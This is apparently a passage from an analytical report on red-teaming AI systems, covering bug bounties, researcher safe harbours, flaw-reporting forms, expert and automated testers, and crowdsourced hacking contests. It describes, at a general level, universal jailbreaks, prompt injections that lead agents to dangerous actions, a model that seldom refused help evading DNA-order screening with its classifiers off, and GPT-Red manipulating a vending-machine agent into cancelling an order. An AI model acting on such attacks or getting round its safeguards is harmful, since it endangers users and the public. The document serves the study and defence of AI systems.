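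There is a good case for excluding most jailbreaks too. The judges at DEF CON learned how quickly people can produce them when each one earns $50. OpenAI's examples include making a model use rude language or reveal information that a search engine would show anyway. Confirming hundreds of these would take staff away from attacks that expose a customer's private data. OpenAI's private campaigns cover more serious subjects, such as biological risks, and researchers have to apply to join. This limits how many people see dangerous answers, but it also makes the testers a selected group instead of an open pool.

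Besides attacks by outsiders, the public bounty covers cases in which one of OpenAI's agents does something harmful, provided the harm is plausible and material. According to SecurityWeek, researchers can earn up to $7,500 for a severe problem that they can reproduce consistently, if they also recommend clear steps to reduce it.

That last condition favours technical people. The pharmacy assistant could explain why a dose was dangerous, but she would not know how to change a language model. The rules would also exclude much of what testers found in Singapore. For example, a tester could not demonstrate direct, material harm from a story that gives the drug user a Malay name. OpenAI may well be right not to pay bounties for such reports, but it then needs another way to hear about them.

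### Permission to test and a place to report

Some people don't test at all because they fear the consequences. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid users to elicit hateful or dangerous answers, which many red-teamers have to do. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and gave no refunds. Such suspensions can quickly cost hundreds of dollars.

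Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend these testers' accounts, or to restore suspended accounts after a fair appeal. They suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers, so that companies could not favour friendly researchers. They also objected to policies, such as Meta's and Anthropic's at the time, that let the company alone decide who had acted in good faith. However, a company can't give anyone immunity from criminal prosecution.

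The number of testers such fears keep away is unknown. Longpre and coauthors drew on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which they note left out people who had been too worried to start. Those discussions did suggest that researchers may choose milder topics to stay out of trouble. A pool could then keep the same number of testers but stop looking for the worst failures.

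Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research that its customers can adopt. Customers that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party pursues them. They can make these promises only for systems they own or control.

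The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. The article also describes Anthropic's policy, which counts testing as good faith only if its sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability. Someone who studies how a model describes different religions might not qualify.

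Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing private data. Developers can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. But developers set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the code doesn't clearly protect a customer who finds a flaw by accident. It also lists bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels as ways developers might learn of problems after release, but doesn't require either.

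A willing tester still has to find out where to send a report. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues argued that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor compatible across organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and drew on consultations with 49 experts. Many researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which channel suited a particular flaw. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53. A person who found a flaw in several companies' models had to fill in a different form for each company.

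They propose a single form for any kind of flaw, with six required questions and up to 30 in all. The first answers determine which other questions appear, and the finished report can be sent to many developers and public databases at once. This would make reporting much easier for people like the pharmacy assistant, who would otherwise have to work out whether a wrong dose is a vulnerability, an incident or neither.

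The form may also create more checking work. If one person sends a mistaken report to ten companies, ten teams have to look into it, and machine-written reports would spread just as easily. But the form also collects details that help staff sort reports, such as the model's version and how the person was using it. Longpre and colleagues leave it to future research to measure whether the form increases reporting or speeds up triage.

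### Vague aims and unreported results

Confirming flaws is of limited use to people outside the company unless they learn what the testers found. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six exercises, including Anthropic's with crowdworkers and the one at DEF CON in 2023. It found that the aims were often vague and that no standards existed for reporting results. Organisers published examples of harmful behaviour for only three of the six exercises, and none gave the full cost. Every exercise revealed problems, but none led a developer to withhold its model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had dealt with them. The paper concludes that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", which reassures people without making them much safer.

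The 2024 exercise at DEF CON addresses much of this criticism. Participants had a specific document to contradict, and the organisers published the numbers of people and reports, the total payments, and the changes to the model card, and described their own mistakes. However, they changed the rules on payment and language partway through, and their paper doesn't give the number of reports they accepted or the hours they spent judging.

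The curl project does better on repairs, since anyone can read its published vulnerabilities and inspect the code that fixes them. OpenAI's bounty has much clearer aims than the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, but in its announcement OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing what people find or what it changes as a result. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether the bounty has made ChatGPT safer.

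Feffer and colleagues also found that none of the six organisers had combined a crowd, open-ended instructions, more generous resources and specialist help in judging the results. DEF CON in 2024 came fairly close, with little initial direction and expert judges, though it lasted only two days. The vast majority of reports still concerned the filter for harmful content, and few participants tested the model card's many other claims. The event's organisers thought this was because people who attend a hacker convention like to break through barriers.

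## What expert teams and automated testers do better

An expert team can look inside an AI system, test it before release and stay on one problem for weeks. Members of the public can test only what a developer lets them use, and most do so in their spare time. Automated testers can try thousands of inputs overnight. For some flaws, these advantages matter more than the size or variety of a tester pool.

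### What Microsoft's team found

Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The team identifies a harm that could result from what a product can do and where people will use it, then works backwards to how that harm could happen. The same model therefore gets more attention when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write fiction. The testers pose as attackers in some tests and as ordinary users in others, and they leave repairs to the staff who build the product.

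Some of the flaws that expert teams found had little to do with AI. One video-processing product used an outdated component that could let an attacker reach internal systems. Someone who only typed questions into the product would probably never have noticed, though a skilled bug bounty hunter might have. In another operation, testers exploited several weaknesses in sequence to reach users' private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that tests of the model alone can miss such attacks.

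The team also needed expert knowledge to judge some answers. It uses AI models to sort simple cases, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but found them less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. It called in specialists for these subjects, and no number of laypeople could have replaced them.

Training also affects what testers do with an ordinary-looking failure. To check an image generator for gender bias, the team asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It generated 50 pictures for each request and labelled them by hand. One picture of a male boss isn't evidence of bias, but 35 or more out of 50 would be, because a generator that chose men and women equally often would produce that many only about once in 300 such tests.

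The team tested one family of models in only four languages (Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English) and found that safety training done in English carried over surprisingly well to the other three. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't know whether this holds for languages with less written material, and tests in those four languages would not have found the wrong dose in Tigrinya. They ask whether public projects could fill such gaps by drawing on people from many backgrounds. They also don't count distinct flaws or describe an outside pool that tested the same products, so we can't tell from their account how much the public would have missed.

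### Access to unreleased models

A chatbot often has several layers of protection. The model itself may refuse a dangerous request, and separate filters, called classifiers, may block the request or the answer. A member of the public sees only the combined result.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a flaw that testers could find only by testing the model separately from its classifiers. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks from AI, got access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, three weeks before its public release. It tested one version with the biological classifiers switched off, one with no biological safeguards at all, and others with every safeguard in place. One set of tasks involved evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Earlier pre-release models had refused all such requests even without classifiers,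 but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused only 2.1%. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request.

With all its safeguards on, the model refused these requests throughout the assessment. In the coverage formula, a public tester's chance of seeing the gap was close to zero, so adding more testers would hardly have helped. The gap still mattered because someone might get past the classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

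SecureBio's testers were outsiders, so this case is stronger evidence for the value of expertise and access than for using employees. A larger group with the same access might also work, but each extra person would make it harder to keep an unprotected model secret.

Experts can also work on one problem for longer. The UK AI Security Institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, and OpenAI describes this as continuing work that isn't tied to one launch. Suppose a flaw takes five days of skilled work to find, and each day's work builds on the day before. One specialist can find it in a week. If 500 members of the public each get 50 minutes, as participants did at DEF CON in 2023, they spend more than 400 hours in total and may all stop partway through the first day's work. They would get further if they shared their progress or if the exercise lasted for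 weeks, but few people can give an unpaid test that much time.

### Biology bounties with vetted testers

Some discoveries are dangerous to make in public. If a contestant got a chatbot to give usable help with a biological weapon and posted the method online, others could use it before the developer fixed the flaw.

A larger pool is more likely to leak such a method. Suppose each person who learns of it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The coverage formula, applied to leaks instead of flaws, then gives a 2% chance of a leak for a team of 20 and an 86% chance for a pool of 2,000.

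OpenAI's biology bounties fall between a closed team and an open pool. They pay for a universal jailbreak, a single input that gets a model to answer every question on a fixed list of questions its safeguards should block. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to succeed with a list of ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for five questions, put to GPT-5.5 in the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool. The company invited specialists from a vetted list and considered applications from anyone else between 23 April and 22 June. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything the participants wrote, received or found.

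On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. OpenAI added GPT-5.6 to the programme, and from 28 July it was the only model participants could test. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Taking applications helps a company find capable people it hadn't thought to invite, but only if their record makes them look capable, so it would be a poor way to find someone like Gray Swan's Melbourne lawyer.

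Paying for a universal jailbreak also directs effort towards the most serious failures, since one method that works on every question is more useful to an attacker than a trick that yields a single answer. But only the first person to succeed could win the April prize, so competition made it worth less to each tester, as in other bounties of that kind. OpenAI may make smaller awards for partial success, but it decides case by case.

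Secrecy also prevents outsiders from learning much. Neither 2026 announcement gives the number of applicants or indicates whether anyone had won, and participants are not allowed to discuss the program. Other developers can't check their own models against the findings, which matters because many attacks in Gray Swan's second agent competition worked on several companies' models. Still, OpenAI may well be right that publishing the findings would be worse.

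### Automated testers and the variety of what they try

An automated tester is software, usually an AI model, that writes test inputs, sends them to a system and uses each response to adjust its next attempt. In 2022, Perez and colleagues used one language model to test another and regarded this as a complement to manual testing. Two years later, OpenAI reported that automated testers still tended to repeat known strategies.

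Automation is useful for tests that need to be repeated many times. Microsoft built its own software for automating tests, partly because it had too many products to test by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use it to estimate how often a failure occurs. Software can also retry old attacks whenever a model changes. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI checked it against jailbreaks from earlier tests, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

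Automated attempts are cheap individually but may be expensive in total. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to search for universal jailbreaks, alongside work by experts and outside testers. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, enough to pay the top biology reward 21 times.

In *Large Empirical Case Study*, Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026) studied how much variety extra automated testers add. They tested an AI agent, based on GPT-4o-mini, that could handle files and email and browse the web. They counted an attack as confirmed only if planted instructions led directly to a dangerous action that succeeded. Between 70% and 90% of their software's alerts did not meet this standard.

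Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 copies of a simple automated tester for a minute each, varying only their random starting points. Twenty copies found four types of attack. Running 100 copies raised the number of confirmed attacks to 54 but found no more types. They conclude that the later copies mostly rediscovered known types. However, they did not count distinct flaws, so some of the 54 attacks may have exposed different weaknesses of the same type. Their software also looked for preset signs of an attack and could have missed attacks without those signs.

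In a smaller comparison, one improved tester found five confirmed attacks, all of one type, while a group of three simpler testers with different settings found two attacks of different types. Bhatt and colleagues see this as a trade-off between the number of attacks found and their variety. But one member of the group found both attacks and the other two found none, so the differences between the three contributed nothing. Each side also used only one random starting point. In another part of the study, the number of alerts ranged from 0 to 16 depending on the starting point, so a rerun might reverse the result.

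In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026), four models each made 100 attempts to break into the same computer, which had three planted weaknesses. A run succeeded fully only if the model exploited all three.

| Model | Fully successful runs out of 100 | Different strategies in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 98 |
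| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 69 |

The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4, which succeeded in 61 runs, because a service outage cut short 39 of its runs and it used a different randomness setting.

The most varied model was therefore not the most reliable. A strategy here is a path through the test, successful or not, and every successful path led to the same three weaknesses, so GPT-4o-mini's 98 strategies do not represent 98 flaws. Gemini would be the better choice for checking whether a known flaw has been fixed, since two runs would both fail about 2% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-4o-mini. The more varied model might do better on a system with many unknown flaws, but this test can't show that because its target had only three planted flaws.

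Developers can also train a tester to vary its methods. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated tester that the company trained alongside a set of defending models. The training rewarded GPT-Red for causing failures and the defenders for resisting its attacks while still doing their tasks. Once the defenders had learned to resist a method, that method no longer earned rewards, so GPT-Red had to look for others. An early version found a class of attack that OpenAI considers new. These attacks could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on the later GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-Red also got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to slash prices and cancel another customer's order.

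These are the developer's own results, but they are reasonable evidence against the view that automation only repeats what people already know. They are weaker evidence that the newer model is safe. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but OpenAI had used GPT-Red's attacks to train it, so it may still be vulnerable to other attackers. OpenAI plans to keep using human and third-party testers alongside GPT-Red.

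### Why people and software are hard to compare

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human testers, using its own copy of the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' agent competition. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. OpenAI counted the scenarios in which each side succeeded at least once, so the figures don't measure how many distinct flaws each side found. OpenAI didn't state in its announcement how many attempts each side made.

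The number of attempts could make a large difference. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success, whoever makes it. Someone who makes 14 attempts at each scenario will succeed in about 13% of them, and someone who makes 182 will succeed in about 84%. The two testers would be equally skilled, and the whole gap would come from the number of attempts. GPT-Red may be far more skilled than the people it faced, but the published percentages aren't enough to establish that.

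Differences in skill are also hard to control for. In 2025, Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 shared challenges, and found that automated attempts succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual attempts 47.6%. They counted solved challenges, not distinct flaws. Only 5.2% of the people used automation, and those who could write a program to attack the challenges were probably better testers to begin with. Some of the advantage may therefore come from their skill rather than their software.

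An automated tester can succeed less often than a person and still find flaws at a lower cost. Suppose a person succeeds in 3% of attempts that cost $5 each, and a program succeeds in 0.2% of attempts that cost 5 cents each. The person's success rate is 15 times as high, but each success costs $167, compared with $25 for the program. A full comparison would also include the cost of training the program. Training GPT-Red took as much computing as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind, which is a lot for one test but little if the company uses GPT-Red on every model for years.

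Developers should also be cautious about concluding that a system is safe because a tester failed to break it. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that both people and software could overcome most of the published defences in the study by adapting their attacks to the defence.

### Palisade's contest between AI agents

Evaluators also test what a system can do, such as whether it could carry out a cyberattack. If they use it badly, they will underestimate the danger. Getting the best performance from a model is called elicitation, and a model's results depend heavily on the software and instructions around it. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) cites a test by Meta in which models originally succeeded 5% of the time on one kind of task. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, raised that to 100% by changing the software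 around the model.

Petrov and Volkov work at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do. They asked whether an open contest would draw out more of AI systems' abilities than in-house evaluators could. In March 2025, they let teams enter AI agents in a hacking competition with 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Later that month, two of the teams, including Palisade's own, entered agents in a larger competition with 62 challenges.

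| Agent | Preparation | Solved in the first event | Solved in the second event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI (outside team) | about 500 hours | 19 of 20 | 20 of 62 |
| Imperturbable (outside individual) | 17 hours | 19 of 20 | did not enter |
| Palisade, using Claude Code | existing product with added instructions | 19 of 20 | 5 of 62 |
| Palisade, using its earlier design | built for a previous study | 14 of 20 | 2 of 62 |

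In the first event, the best outside and in-house agents tied. The challenges were too easy to separate them, since a 500-hour project and an existing product with a few added instructions got the same score. Petrov and Volkov had set the difficulty so that their earlier design would solve about half the challenges. It solved 14, and the stronger agents solved nearly all the challenges.

The set-up could explain most of the outsiders' lead in the second event. About two-thirds of the challenges required agents to interact with other computers, which Palisade had not designed its agents to do, so they could attempt only about 21. If CAI had solved those at its overall rate of 32%, it would have solved about seven, not far above Palisade's five.

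The mistake lends some support to outside testing. An in-house team that had tested alone might have concluded that AI agents could do no better than 5 out of 62. But it took only one competent outside team, using different software, to correct that impression. Project Zero's correction of Meta's figure also came from a small group of specialists rather than a crowd.

Palisade's recruitment is more direct evidence for openness. Palisade invited nine start-ups that work on AI for hacking, and none of them took part. CAI's team, from another such start-up, approached Palisade uninvited. If Palisade had relied on its own list, it would have missed the best agent in both events.

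### When every tester can use an AI model

Testers of all kinds now use AI models to suggest inputs and write reports, which should make the average tester better. But if everyone consults the same model, the pool may become less varied, much as the curl project received near-identical reports from people who had run similar tools.

An invented example shows how an AI assistant can make each tester more likely to find a flaw but the pool as a whole less likely to find it. Working alone, each tester has a 5% chance of finding the flaw. There is a 20% chance that their AI assistant suggests a useful approach, which gives anyone who follows it a 50% chance. Otherwise, the assistant's advice leads them away from the flaw, and their chance falls to 1%.

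| Testers | Chance of finding the flaw unaided | Chance with the same assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 50 | 92% | 52% |

The assistant doubles one person's chance of finding the flaw but nearly halves the pool's, because when its advice is useless, all 50 people have given up their own ideas and go wrong together. If each person had still had a 5% chance in those cases, the pool's chance would have risen slightly, to 94%.

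The closest evidence for this effect comes from Bhatt and colleagues, whose copies of a program stopped finding new types of attack after the first 20. People who share a model should repeat each other less than copies of a program do, because they still ask it different things and ignore different suggestions.

Human testers' knowledge is losing some of its value. In SecureBio's testing, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a hard virology test, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Microsoft's judgement in January 2025 that only specialists could reliably assess answers on such subjects may therefore need revisiting. But recognising that a particular answer would help an attacker is a different skill from answering set questions, and SecureBio still had its own virologists question the model by hand.

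An AI judge can also share the weakness it is meant to detect. If the insurer checked its chatbot with a model trained on similar data, and that data included little Tigrinya, the judge might mark the adult dose as correct. Running more automated tests would then repeat the error, while one parent who speaks Tigrinya could notice it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think people are still needed to decide which risks to look for, define harms that nobody has listed, and notice when an answer makes them uncomfortable. Their team has studied how chatbots respond to people in distress, with help from experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. Software can produce any number of such conversations, but people who understand the situation must first describe what a bad response looks like.

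An organiser can protect a pool's variety by asking people to write down their own ideas before they consult a model, or by giving them different models. Erdem's results offer some support for the second approach, because two of the four models usually attacked the file server first, while the other two began with the website.
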